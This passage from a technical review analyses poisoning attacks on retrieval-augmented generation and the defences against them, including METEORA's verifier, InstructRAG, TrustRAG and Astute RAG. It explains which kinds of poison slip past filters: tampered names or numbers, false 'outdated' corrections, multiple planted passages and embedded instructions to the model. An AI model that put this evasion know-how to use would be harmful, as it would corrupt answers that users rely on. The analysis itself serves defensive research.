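In practice poison would be rarer than in the experiment, and precision would fall further. If one question in 100 had a poisoned passage and the error rate on clean passages stayed the same, then over 10,000 questions the verifier would catch 47 poisoned passages and discard around 2,100 clean ones, a precision of about 2%. Losing that little evidence may be acceptable, but staff inspecting the discarded passages for signs of an attack would have to read about 45 for each poisoned one.

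### Why instruction violations dominate

The preprint breaks down the flags on poisoned passages by type. All the numbers in this table are percentages.

| Dataset | Instruction | Factual | Contradiction | Total | Verifier precision | Verifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 42.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 44.0 | 44 | 61 |
| PrivacyQA | 43.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 49.0 | 49 | 48 |
| QASPER | 32.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 42.0 | 42 | 46 |
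| FinQA | 37.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 39.0 | 39 | 48 |
| MAUD | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 46 | 34 |
| CUAD | 24.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 26 | 45 |

The developers report that instruction violations make up 87% of detections, though the preprint's numbers work out to about 92%. The developers conclude that attackers target procedure rather than facts.

The way the researchers made the poison is evidence against this. Acting as the attackers, they used a prompt that asked for a wrong but plausible answer and a text to support it, and that mentioned no procedure. The flags therefore show how the verifier labelled false statements of fact, and there are simpler explanations for the label it used.

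The categories overlap, so some of the instruction flags may really be contradictions. The flagging instructions for the TickTick question, for example, cover contradictions with other parts of the policy, so either "contradiction" or "instruction violation" would correctly describe such a conflict.

The prompt also makes factual flags hard to raise, and Llama's training often provides no relevant information, such as which state's law governs an obscure marketing agreement. Consistent with this, factual flags are most common for research papers and the privacy policies of well-known apps, which may have been in the training data, and almost absent for contracts and merger agreements.

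The flag may instead mark a poor fit with the rationale. A small model writing 100 words of imitation legal text will often produce something vague or slightly off the question, and the verifier could discard it for that reason without detecting that it is false. Clean passages that don't help with the question would receive the same flag, which would explain why the verifier discards so many of them. If so, an attacker could avoid the flag by writing a better-targeted passage.

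Comparing the flags on clean passages would help decide between these explanations, but the breakdown doesn't include them. Its denominator is also unclear. The preprint describes the percentages as shares of all poisoned passages, so each total should equal the recall, but the totals match the precision instead. For merger agreements, the total is 46%, while recall was 34%. Most of the totals for shorter passages also match the precision.

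The percentages are most likely shares of all flagged passages. If so, 46% of the flags on merger agreements were instruction violations on poisoned passages, and the other 54% were on clean passages, for unstated reasons. A full breakdown would also show how often the verifier flagged a true passage for contradicting a poisoned one it had accepted earlier.

Contradictions account for less than 2% of flags on every dataset. The developers suggest that explicit contradictions are either rare or hard to detect, and an independent study by Gokul and colleagues supports the second explanation. They tested four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,867 sets of documents. Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the four, had written contradictions into some of the sets. All four models were usually right when they reported a contradiction, but they missed many. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved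 the Claude models' results but worsened the larger Llama model's, so it might not help METEORA's verifier. Two expert annotators also struggled, spotting the problem in just 17 of 40 cases where two documents conflict only in light of a third.

Gokul and colleagues gave the models the full documents, but METEORA's verifier has to find contradictions between a passage and a set of summaries, which is probably harder.

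### The Fiverr example

The developers' example of poison, about who can see the jobs a user posts on Fiverr, shows how a false passage can avoid all three flags. It begins with general assurances that Fiverr encrypts job postings and messages, and will never sell, rent or share user content without explicit agreement. It then falsely claims that "your job posts are only visible to you".

The verifier can flag a passage as a contradiction only if it conflicts with an accepted passage. The passage marked as correct covers only the usage data that Fiverr records, and Fiverr could record all of it and still hide job posts from other users. This passage doesn't answer the question, so it doesn't contradict the false answer, regardless of which passage the verifier reads first.

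A factual flag is more likely, because a marketplace on which no freelancer can see a job would be useless, and a careful reader would notice. But the verifier has to reach this conclusion by itself, with more than 90% confidence, despite being told to assume that the passage is valid. The reassuring sentences before the false one also make the passage look normal, because they are ordinary privacy-policy language.

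The poisoned passage is unlikely to receive an instruction flag, because it fits a rationale about the visibility of job posts better than the correct passage does. A verifier that strictly follows such a rationale will keep the false passage and discard the true one.

Real users often ask questions that a collection can't answer, and an attacker can then supply an answer without competing with a correct one. This test question is an example, since even a system with no poisoned documents couldn't answer it from the marked passage. It is fair to call it a bad test question for that reason, but it does reflect real use.

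### The human study and what the experiment left out

*Ranking Free RAG* also reports a human check of the verifier on 100 examples, with 86% agreement and an average confidence of 3.64 out of 5. This agreement rate is compatible with the much lower F1 of 0.44. Suppose 12 of the 100 passages were poisoned and the reviewers recognised all of them. A verifier with the average precision and recall would catch about six, miss six and wrongly flag eight clean passages. It would agree with the reviewers on 86 passages, compared with 88 for a verifier that never flagged anything.

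Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trustworthy RAG* that their filter's accuracy can hide how much poison it misses. The filter combines entailment checks with searches for suspicious wording and other signals. About 15 of the 100 samples in each test were poisoned, so labelling every sample clean would have been about 85% accurate. On a mixture of attacks, the filter was 91% accurate but caught only 40% of the poisoned samples.

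They also tested different kinds of poison separately, which METEORA's developers did not. Their filter caught every planted instruction and 53% of the contradicting statements added to documents, but none of the edits that replaced a name or number in an existing sentence. These rates are rough, since each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, and the filter works differently from METEORA's verifier. Still, small edits are an obvious threat to contracts. If someone changes "Nevada" to "Delaware" in the only clause on governing law, the passage still fits the rationale, and nothing in the other passages or the model's training data contradicts it. METEORA's experiment used only newly written paragraphs, so it did not test such edits.

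The most important missing measurement is the attack success rate. The developers counted how many poisoned passages the verifier flagged, but not how often the system then gave the false answer. They tested answer accuracy separately from poisoning. The project page, *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG*, states that a single coherent false passage is enough to corrupt an answer. If that were always true, the attack would still succeed on 53% of the questions whose poisoned passage reached the verifier. The real rate could be lower, because the generator may prefer a true passage that is also present, or higher, if the verifier discards the true passage.

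The developers planted one poisoned passage per question, while the earlier study whose method they followed had planted five. They argue that a single passage is harder to detect because several would form a visible pattern. That may be true, but an attacker who plants five needs only one of them to get through. If the verifier caught each with a probability of 0.47, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reached the generator would be

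$$1 - 0.47^5 \approx 0.98.$$

The decisions would not really be independent. Catching one poisoned passage might help the verifier recognise the others, or accepting one might make the next look more credible, because the verifier's summary would then agree with it.

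## Whether a coherent reason tells a true passage from a false one

METEORA's verifier is a small model with a lenient prompt, so a stronger model might catch far more poisoned passages with the same method. How many more depends on whether false passages are harder to justify than true ones. Garbled and off-topic passages are harder to justify, but fluent false passages that answer the question mostly aren't. A reason for using a passage explains how it supports an answer, and false evidence can support a false answer.

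### The case for asking for a reason

Some poisoned text has no sensible use as evidence. A model asked to explain how a string of tuned characters helps to answer a question about OpenAI has no basis for an explanation. The same is true of a passage that mostly repeats the question so that the retriever will fetch it. A hidden instruction to answer "Tim Cook" concerns the question but gives no grounds for the answer, and a model that explained its choice truthfully would have to write that it was following an instruction in the passage.

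Unlike a similarity score, a written reason can also be checked. If a model writes that a passage names the chief executive and dates the appointment, a person or a second model can compare both statements with the passage. After an attack, the operator can look up why the system accepted the text. In *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024), the model explains how the passages lead to its answer, and the paper lists easier checking of answers among the advantages of this approach.

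The best argument for requiring reasons may be that it forces attackers to be specific. For a passage about Tim Cook to be well justified, it has to state that he took over, and preferably when. Another passage or the model's own knowledge might contradict either detail. Vague poison is less likely to be contradicted but harder to justify. This specificity helps the defence only if a second check looks for contradictions, because the reason itself doesn't reveal them.

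### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a verifier keeps every passage for which it can write a coherent reason. The odds that a kept passage is poisoned follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{kept})} = \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{clean})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, poisoned and clean passages pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a passage is clean. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger that evidence becomes.

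Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages are poisoned. If 95% of the clean passages and 90% of the poisoned ones get a coherent reason, the verifier keeps 760 clean and 180 poisoned passages. The likelihood ratio, poisoned to clean, is 0.95, and the poisoned share falls only from 20% to 19%. If only 20% of the poisoned passages get a coherent reason, the verifier keeps 40 of them, the ratio is 0.21, and the poisoned share falls to 5%. The verifier keeps 760 clean passages in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it finds a coherent reason for a poisoned passage.

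METEORA's verifier kept 53% of the poisoned passages and nearly all the clean ones, a ratio of about 0.55 between the two rates. At that ratio, a retrieved set that was 20% poison would be about 12% poison after filtering.

The measured ratio depends on the kind of poison in the test. If half of the 200 poisoned passages are garbled and pass 5% of the time, and the other half are fluent and pass 90% of the time, the verifier keeps 95 of them. The poisoned share falls to 11%, but 90 of those 95 passages are fluent falsehoods. Against an attacker who writes only fluent text, the ratio goes back to 0.95.

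The ratio can also rise above 1, and the test then increases the poisoned share. This happens because many clean passages don't help with the question. If a strict verifier can justify only 40% of the clean passages but 90% of the poisoned ones, it keeps 320 clean and 180 poisoned passages, and the poisoned share rises from 20% to 36%.

The ShieldRAG paper, by a different Wei and colleagues, gives a real example. Someone asks how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The correct answer is four, but the retriever returns two poisoned passages that give it as five, along with three clean passages. One of the clean passages mentions a catchphrase from the series, and the other two are about OC, the active ingredient in pepper spray. A verifier that asked for a good reason to use each passage would discard all three clean passages and keep both poisoned ones.

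### Supporting an answer and being true

Systems that check evidence often test whether it supports an answer, which is easy to confuse with testing whether the answer is true. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) carefully distinguishes support from its absence. Its verifier runs an entailment check on a proposed answer and the retrieved passages, then labels the answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The "insufficient" label includes cases where the passages are on topic but lack a necessary fact. The system treats "supported" answers as safe and gives only those.

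If all the retrieved passages state that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the answer "Tim Cook" is supported and "Sam Altman" is refuted. Both labels are correct under the definitions, and a better verifier would assign them with more confidence.

To make refuted answers for their test examples, Qiu and colleagues changed a name, number or date in the correct answer, or switched yes and no, and kept the true passages. An attacker changes the passages instead. If only the answer or only the passages are false, comparing them reveals a contradiction but doesn't show which is false. If both are false and agree with each other, the check can't distinguish them from a true answer with true evidence.

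Checking whether passages support an answer is still useful, because many wrong answers come from incomplete evidence, and a system that has to explain how its passages lead to an answer can detect a missing step. Qiu and colleagues took questions that need several facts and removed some of the necessary ones. Their verifier averaged an F1 of 0.91 over the three labels, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. This skill did not carry over to HaluBench, a test of detecting made-up answers, where the verifier's F1 for unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

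Written rationales can also be uninformative to auditors. RORA, which Qiu and colleagues cite, found that they can merely paraphrase the label they are meant to justify. For example, an auditor learns almost nothing from a note that a passage is useful because it answers the question.

### InstructRAG as a test

InstructRAG tests the idea more directly than METEORA because its model writes its reasons after reading the passages, whereas METEORA's model writes them from the question alone. All the passages stay in the prompt, and the model writes out which ones are useful as it works towards an answer.

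To prepare the system, Wei, Chen and Meng took questions with known answers and retrieved passages for each. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to identify the useful passages and explain how their contents lead to the known answer. These explanations serve either as examples in the prompt or as training data. For a new question, the model is given the retrieved passages but not the answer, and writes a similar explanation that includes its own answer.

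This helps with passages that are merely irrelevant. On Natural Questions, the model with examples answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.8% when it received only the passages. Its accuracy kept rising as the retriever returned more passages, even though a growing share of them were useless.

But Wei, Chen and Meng tested only against ordinary retrieval errors, and their examples all explain how passages lead to a correct answer. None includes a persuasive passage that supports a wrong answer. Models also produce such explanations easily. In one variant, the model received the right answer but no passages, and had to explain the answer from its own knowledge. Using those explanations as examples barely changed accuracy on PopQA, another set of factual questions (64.1% instead of 64.2%). Models may therefore learn a format from the examples more than a way of weighing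 evidence.

Wei and colleagues, who developed ShieldRAG, compared InstructRAG with ordinary RAG and several other defences under attack. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, MS-MARCO (web search questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from different documents). The retriever fetched five passages per question. The generators were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, all from 2024, and GPT-4o also judged the answers. When they tested one attack at a time, they appear to have planted five poisoned passages per question, enough to fill the context. The table shows their HotpotQA results as percentages.

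| Generator | System | Attack success, PoisonedRAG | Attack success, AuthChain | Accuracy under AuthChain | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary RAG | 98 | 92 | 6 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | InstructRAG | 98 | 90 | 8 | 84 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Ordinary RAG | 97 | 90 | 6 | 81 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | InstructRAG | 94 | 90 | 9 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary RAG | 97 | 87 | 11 | 55 |
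| Llama-3.1-8B | InstructRAG | 86 | 19 | 15 | 22 |

With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 98% of the HotpotQA questions with or without InstructRAG, which has the model write reasons. InstructRAG lowered the rate from 95% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 88% to 81% on MS-MARCO. With Mistral-Nemo-12B on MS-MARCO, however, InstructRAG raised the rate from 82% to 91%. If all five passages make the same false claim, a model can write a good reason for the wrong answer from each of them.

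The apparent exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where InstructRAG cut AuthChain's success rate from 87% to 19% but raised accuracy under attack only from 11% to 15%. About two thirds of the replies matched neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. Even without poison, this system answered only 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the same model with no passages. The attack probably succeeded less often because the system rarely gave a usable answer.

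Something probably went wrong with this set-up. On Natural Questions it was 26% accurate without poisoned passages, while Wei, Chen and Meng reached 62% with the previous version of Llama. It also still gave the attacker's answer 86% of the time under PoisonedRAG, whose passages are short and blunt.

### When only one passage is poisoned

Any defence that relies on the passages faces its hardest case when all five are poisoned. Wei and colleagues also tested InstructRAG with one poisoned passage per question, drawn at random from three attacks. With GPT-4o, InstructRAG raised the success rate from 48% to 63% on HotpotQA and from 24% to 35% on MS-MARCO, and left it at 39% on Natural Questions. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, it lowered the rate by 7 to 11 points. Each rate comes from 100 questions and could easily be off by five points or more, so these results show no consistent benefit.

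In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) got much better results from InstructRAG. They tested their new attack, AuthChain, on the same three datasets, again with five retrieved passages, and with one poisoned passage per question. They compared it with PoisonedRAG and with HijackRAG, whose passages contain an instruction to print a particular answer. The figures below are each attack's success rate, averaged over six generators and all three datasets.

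| Planted passage | Ordinary RAG | InstructRAG | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG (an order to the model) | 45% | 32% | 29% |
| PoisonedRAG (a short false statement) | 54% | 31% | 42% |
| AuthChain (linked claims with endorsements) | 82% | 42% | 49% |

Here, writing reasons substantially reduced the attacks' success, but the pattern is the opposite of what the argument for reasons implies. Instructions to the model should be the hardest text to justify, yet the success rate of attacks that used them fell the least. The rate fell the most for AuthChain, whose passages look most like evidence, though AuthChain also started with the highest rate and remained the most successful attack.

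Chang and colleagues attribute AuthChain's advantage under InstructRAG to its "more compelling rationales", but their results give little support for this explanation. AuthChain led PoisonedRAG by 29 percentage points without InstructRAG and by 11 points with it, so asking for reasons narrowed the gap.

A third result falls in between. Korn cites a separate benchmark in which InstructRAG lowered CorruptRAG's success rate on Natural Questions by 26 percentage points. CorruptRAG is the attack that presents the true answer as outdated.

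The first two teams used different mixes of attacks and may have set InstructRAG up differently, which could explain why their results disagree. The scoring can't explain it. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. That should inflate the success rate for InstructRAG, whose replies discuss several passages, but they reported the lower rates.

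If the benefit with one poisoned passage is real, it probably comes from comparing passages, since a model that writes about all five has to consider the false claim alongside the other four. This would explain why the benefit mostly vanishes when all five are poisoned, even though each passage is as easy or hard to justify as before.

### What models find convincing

AuthChain's passages read like short, well-sourced articles because of their linked claims and endorsements. They are also fluent, as Chang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 33, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG and 381 for HijackRAG.

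They tested the endorsements separately. For 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, they replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then mixed the altered documents with genuine ones. When three quarters of the documents were genuine, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer to 2.5% of the questions. After they added an institutional endorsement and a recent date to the false documents, it gave the wrong answer to 46.1%. The added text probably also repeated the false answer, which may account for part of the effect. The endorsement was invented too, so it added no real evidence for the false answer.

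A second experiment applied the other half of AuthChain to true documents, rewriting them to connect everything in the question and mixing them with poisoned ones. When three quarters of the documents were poisoned, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% with the original wording to 88.2% with the rewritten version. A complete, connected account therefore makes both true and false documents more persuasive. This is consistent with a likelihood ratio near 1, since honest writers and attackers can both produce the features that persuade models.

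A verifier might not do better if it were asked directly how convincing a passage is. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), models answered controversial yes-or-no questions from two paragraphs, one for each side. The researchers recorded which paragraph the answer followed, using both orders to cancel out any effect of position, and also asked the models whether they found each paragraph persuasive. The two measures had little correlation. These models are old by now, but the result is a problem for any system in which one model rates the evidence and another uses it, because a passage that the verifier rates as weak may be the one that sways the generator.

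*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence on most measures. The models also used unreliable evidence in their answers, but their confidence did not properly reflect that it was unreliable. This matches the pattern for reasons, which help identify irrelevant passages but not unreliable ones.

Chang and colleagues recommend that defenders examine the credibility and origin of the evidence instead of relying on the authority a passage claims. For example, if a passage cites an institution's announcement, a system could look for the announcement on the institution's own site. But this requires information from outside the passage, which reasoning about the text cannot replace.

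### Four ways of weighing the same evidence

More elaborate reasoning might still separate true passages from false ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested this with 638 claims about politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life. For each claim, a verifier received three documents and chose one of six labels, ranging from true to false, with a separate one for uncertain. The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three of the documents with poisoned ones, and gave every verifier the same documents.

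They compared four strategies:

- *Direct* uses a single judgement.
- *RAFTS* writes arguments for and against the claim and has a judge decide between them.
- *SAFE* splits the claim into separate facts and checks each one.
- *STEEL* assesses the evidence in several stages before deciding.

The contrast is clearest for two of the four kinds of poison, tampered documents and instruction documents. Tampered documents are real news or institutional texts in which a decisive name, number, date or causal link has been changed. Instruction documents are made to look like official texts and contain an order for the verifier to ignore all other evidence. The table gives percentage accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the number of tokens used per correct verdict when no document was poisoned.

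| Strategy | No poison | One of three tampered | All three tampered | One of three an instruction | All three instructions | Tokens per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.7 | 39.2 | 8.8 | 47.5 | 1.9 | 2,000 |
| RAFTS | 49.8 | 31.5 | 12.2 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 4,280 |
| SAFE | 46.2 | 27.1 | 5.6 | 39.5 | 2.0 | 8,430 |
| STEEL | 52.5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 2,890 |

STEEL's staged assessment is effective against poisoned documents that consist of instructions. One such document made no difference to its accuracy. With GPT-5.4 as the model, its accuracy was still 42.8% when all three documents were instructions, compared with 53.9% without poison. This is good evidence for the first part of the case for reasons, since careful assessment exposed text that wasn't evidence.

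None of this protection carried over to altered facts. With three tampered documents, STEEL's accuracy with GPT-5.4 fell to 6.3%. On average, tampering did the most damage of the four kinds of poison, and METEORA's developers didn't test it. A tampered document keeps the structure, style and apparent source of the original, so any reason for using the original also applies to the tampered version.

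RAFTS is the closest of the four to a system that decides by written reasons. With GPT-5.4, one tampered document out of three cut its accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, while the direct judgement fell only from 50.2% to 38.7%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which requires the exact label. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for nearby labels, such as "mostly true" instead of "true". On that measure RAFTS still lost far more than the direct judgement, falling from 82.5 to 61.4 while the direct judgement fell from 77.2 to 69.8. RAFTS often missed by a step or two, perhaps because a case for each side makes a middling verdict look reasonable.

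SAFE used about four times as many tokens per correct verdict as the direct judgement, and with DeepSeek it was less accurate at every level of tampering. When all three documents had been tampered with, SAFE used 71,900 tokens per correct verdict, compared with 14,110 for the direct judgement. Checking each fact separately doesn't help if every check relies on the same false document.

Judging claims is a different task from answering questions, and even the best verifier scored only 53.9% without poisoned documents. With three documents, a single tampered one makes up a third of the evidence, a larger share than many attackers could achieve.

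### Do more deliberate designs resist better?

Korn tested a lighter dose, one poisoned passage per question, on four complete RAG designs that all used GPT-5-mini:

- *Ordinary RAG* retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- *Agentic RAG* lets the model search repeatedly and decide when it has enough evidence.
- *Debate* gives each of the ten passages to a separate model, has the models argue over several rounds, and combines their answers.
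- *Recursive processing* collects whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages in all, and has the model write code to search and compare them.

The attack success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without poison and for which it retrieved the poisoned passage.

| Design | Accuracy without poison | Attack success, plainly written false passage | Attack success, CorruptRAG |
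|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive processing | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The two designs that investigate further resist poisoning much better than ordinary RAG, but it is less clear that better reasoning is the cause. In the recursive design, the poisoned passage sits among thousands of others instead of nine, and Korn acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this dilution from the effect of the processing. The recursive design is also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for ordinary RAG.

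The debate results are the most relevant to the value of reasons. Claiming that the true answer is outdated gave the attacker almost no advantage over a plain falsehood, perhaps because the models dropped the persuasive wording from their arguments. But the debate ended with the attacker's answer nearly half the time. The models could detect that they disagreed but had no reliable way to settle who was right. Even without poison, the system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. Korn cautions that this version differs from the original debate system and that its results may understate what the approach can do.

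Agentic RAG coped well with plain falsehoods, probably because it could look for confirmation elsewhere, but CorruptRAG's framing nearly tripled the attack's success. Korn searched the wrong answers for the attack's typical wording, such as "outdated" or "latest data", and found it in 63% of those from agentic RAG and 34% of those from ordinary RAG. In these cases the model had adopted the attacker's explanation as well as the answer.

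This makes written reasons hard for people to audit. An auditor who reads that older sources gave one name and newer data corrected it will find nothing wrong with the logic, and real corrections look the same. The auditor would have to check whether the newer data exist.

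## Checking passages against what the model already knows

A passage containing a false correction may have nothing suspicious in it, but it may contradict the model's own knowledge. Two defences, Astute RAG and TrustRAG, use that knowledge to judge retrieved passages. TrustRAG in particular scores well on standard benchmarks, but the models can answer most of the benchmark questions without retrieval.

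### How Astute RAG weighs memory against passages

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses poor search results in general, including those caused by deliberate poisoning. Its system works entirely through prompts and needs no training.

Before the model processes any retrieved passages, it generates its own passages about the question from its training knowledge. It may generate none if it has no reliable information. When limited to one passage per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one for about 69% of questions.

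The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or retrieval. The model then groups the passages that agree with one another and sets aside the irrelevant ones. It proposes an answer for each group and picks the one it considers most reliable, based on criteria that include the source, the number of passages that agree and how thorough they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) also describes the system and adds the model's own confidence to these criteria.

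In one of the developers' examples, someone asks who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly names Zachary Levi, and one of the ten retrieved passages agrees. Four others name Jason Lee, and the remaining five are irrelevant. The model assigns 95% confidence to Jason Lee and 25% to Zachary Levi, and answers correctly. Agreement among the retrieved passages decided this case, so four planted passages naming someone else could have had the same effect.

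Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's memory is right when it conflicts with retrieved passages. They took 1,000 questions, retrieved ten passages for each through Google, and compared Claude's answers with and without the passages. The answers conflicted for 19.2% of the questions. The answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer from the passages in 52.6%, so always following memory would have caused about ten more errors than always following the passages. Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of the conflicts, so weighing the two sources worked much better than always trusting either one.

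### How TrustRAG combines clustering with memory

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) runs another test before the memory check. An attacker who plants several passages for one question often generates them with the same prompt, so they are nearly alike. TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose members are too similar. The thresholds are a cosine similarity of 0.85 and a score of 0.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The wording check protects clean passages that fall in the same cluster as a poisoned one.

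Clustering can't find a lone poisoned passage, because there is no other poisoned passage for it to resemble. On Natural Questions, with one of the three encoders tested, the F1 score for detecting poison was 0.98 with five planted passages, 0.90 with two and 0.03 with one. Clustering also removes clean passages that resemble each other. When no passages were poisoned, it kept 88% of them on Natural Questions but only 67% on MS-MARCO.

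The remaining passages then go through the memory check. The model writes up to 50 words about the question from memory, or states that it doesn't know. It then merges this text with the passages, leaving out any that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or seem to dictate an answer without context. For the final answer, the model receives the merged evidence and its own text separately, along with a warning that the external information may be untrustworthy.

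The model's own text matters most when a single poisoned passage has got past the clustering. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and one poisoned passage per question. Removing the model's own text lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 82% to 50% and raised the attack success rate from 9% to 34%. Without any poison, removing it also lowered accuracy, from 82% to 64%, so the text was supplying answers as well as exposing false ones.

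### The same questions with retrieval switched off

In the ShieldRAG comparison, Wei and colleagues also had each model answer without any passages, because a system that retrieves nothing can't retrieve poisoned documents. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ranges covering the PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and SentAttack attacks. SentAttack tunes sentences to make a document rank higher.

| Generator | Questions | Model alone | TrustRAG under attack | Astute RAG under attack | Ordinary RAG, no poison |
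|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 82 | 74–75 | 35–74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 90 | 91–92 | 57–89 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | MS-MARCO | 94 | 93 | 65–95 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 56 | 54–56 | 47–59 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 81 | 75–85 | 70–79 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MS-MARCO | 82 | 84–89 | 72–89 | 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | HotpotQA | 71 | 71–74 | 34–76 | 81 |
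| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Natural Questions | 73 | 75–77 | 49–65 | 72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | MS-MARCO | 78 | 81–82 | 48–74 | 91 |
| Average | | 78.6 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 80.1 |

Under attack, TrustRAG's average accuracy is within half a percentage point of the model's accuracy without retrieval. This is a substantial improvement over ordinary RAG, whose accuracy PoisonedRAG cut to between 2% and 18%, but switching retrieval off would give about the same result. Even without poisoned documents, retrieval raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on all three question sets.

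TrustRAG matches memory probably because poisoned passages seem to have filled the whole context in these tests. If the clustering removes them all, the model can answer only from its own knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and five poisoned passages per question, they report 38% for the model alone and 67% for TrustRAG. But poisoned passages made up about 99% of the top five, and the clustering removed nearly all of them, so hardly any evidence can have remained and the 67% must also come mostly from memory. A model that first writes down what it knows may answer better than one that answers straight away, which would make 38% a poor estimate of what the model knows.

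TrustRAG sometimes beats the model answering from memory. Its clearest lead is with Llama on MS-MARCO, where it scored 84% to 89%, compared with 82% for the model alone. It is also a few points ahead with Mistral on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but gaps that small mean little on 100 questions. Its clearest loss is with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, where it scored 74% to 75% and the model alone scored 82%. It scored only 77% there without poisoned passages, so much of the loss comes from how it handles ordinary ones.

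TrustRAG also scored lower than the model answering from memory when the poisoned passages no longer resembled one another. In another test, Wei and colleagues drew five poisoned passages for each question at random from the three attacks. With Llama, TrustRAG scored 45% on HotpotQA, 68% on Natural Questions and 75% on MS-MARCO, 7 to 13 points lower than Llama alone.

Astute RAG has no clustering step, and it did much worse when poisoned passages filled the context. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 82% of the 100 HotpotQA questions correctly, but with Astute RAG it gave the AuthChain attack's false answer to 61%. If GPT-4o's answers without passages are stable, it switched from a correct answer to the attacker's on at least 43 questions.

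Overall accuracy can't show how well a defence separates true passages from false ones. If the model alone can answer a share $m$ of the questions, accuracy is

$$A = m\,a_{\text{known}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two terms $a$ are the system's accuracy on questions that the model can and cannot answer alone. Llama knew 81% of the Natural Questions answers, and TrustRAG scored 81% under PoisonedRAG. That fits a system that gets every known question right and every other question wrong. It equally fits one that gets 90% of the known questions and 43% of the others right. The second system would be far more useful, but telling the two apart requires separate scores for the questions that the model can't answer alone.

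### When memory is empty or wrong

A private marketing contract isn't in a model's training data, so the model can't recall which state's law governs the contract. If the model returns no answer from memory, the memory check has no effect, and the system can only compare the passages with one another. METEORA's verifier had the same limitation and raised almost no factual flags on contracts and merger agreements.

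If the model guesses instead, its guess can help the attacker. Attackers choose false answers that sound plausible, and the model's guesses will also be plausible, so the two may match. For example, if the model guessed Delaware because Delaware law is common in American business, the system would count that guess as support for a poisoned passage naming Delaware. Something similar happened in the *Alvin* example, where the model's wrong passage and one of the retrieved passages named the same actor.

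Obscure public facts are an intermediate case. On PopQA, which covers rarely discussed facts, the four models that Wang and colleagues tested answered 23% to 30% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Astute RAG scored 33% to 44%, compared with 33% to 36% for ordinary RAG, and the smallest model gained nothing from the switch. The passages came from normal search results. If an attacker had poisoned them, the models' memory could have supplied the true answer to at most three questions in ten.

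### Rejecting a true correction

A model's memory also goes out of date. When a company replaces its chief executive, every accurate passage about the change conflicts with the memory of a model trained earlier. A strict memory check would discard those passages and keep the outdated ones.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, report what looks like a case of this error. They tested several defences with a DeepSeek model on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about current news. Without an attack, ordinary RAG answered 75% correctly and Astute RAG only 35%. Ordinary RAG still scored 38% with a poisoned passage at the top of the results, so on these questions Astute RAG reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

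Outdated knowledge is a likely cause, but Chen and colleagues don't investigate it. Astute RAG also did better on their other test, which has 500 questions whose answers change over time. It scored 73% when it could reread all the earlier passages and 64% when it received only its previous answer, while ordinary RAG scored 71% in both settings.

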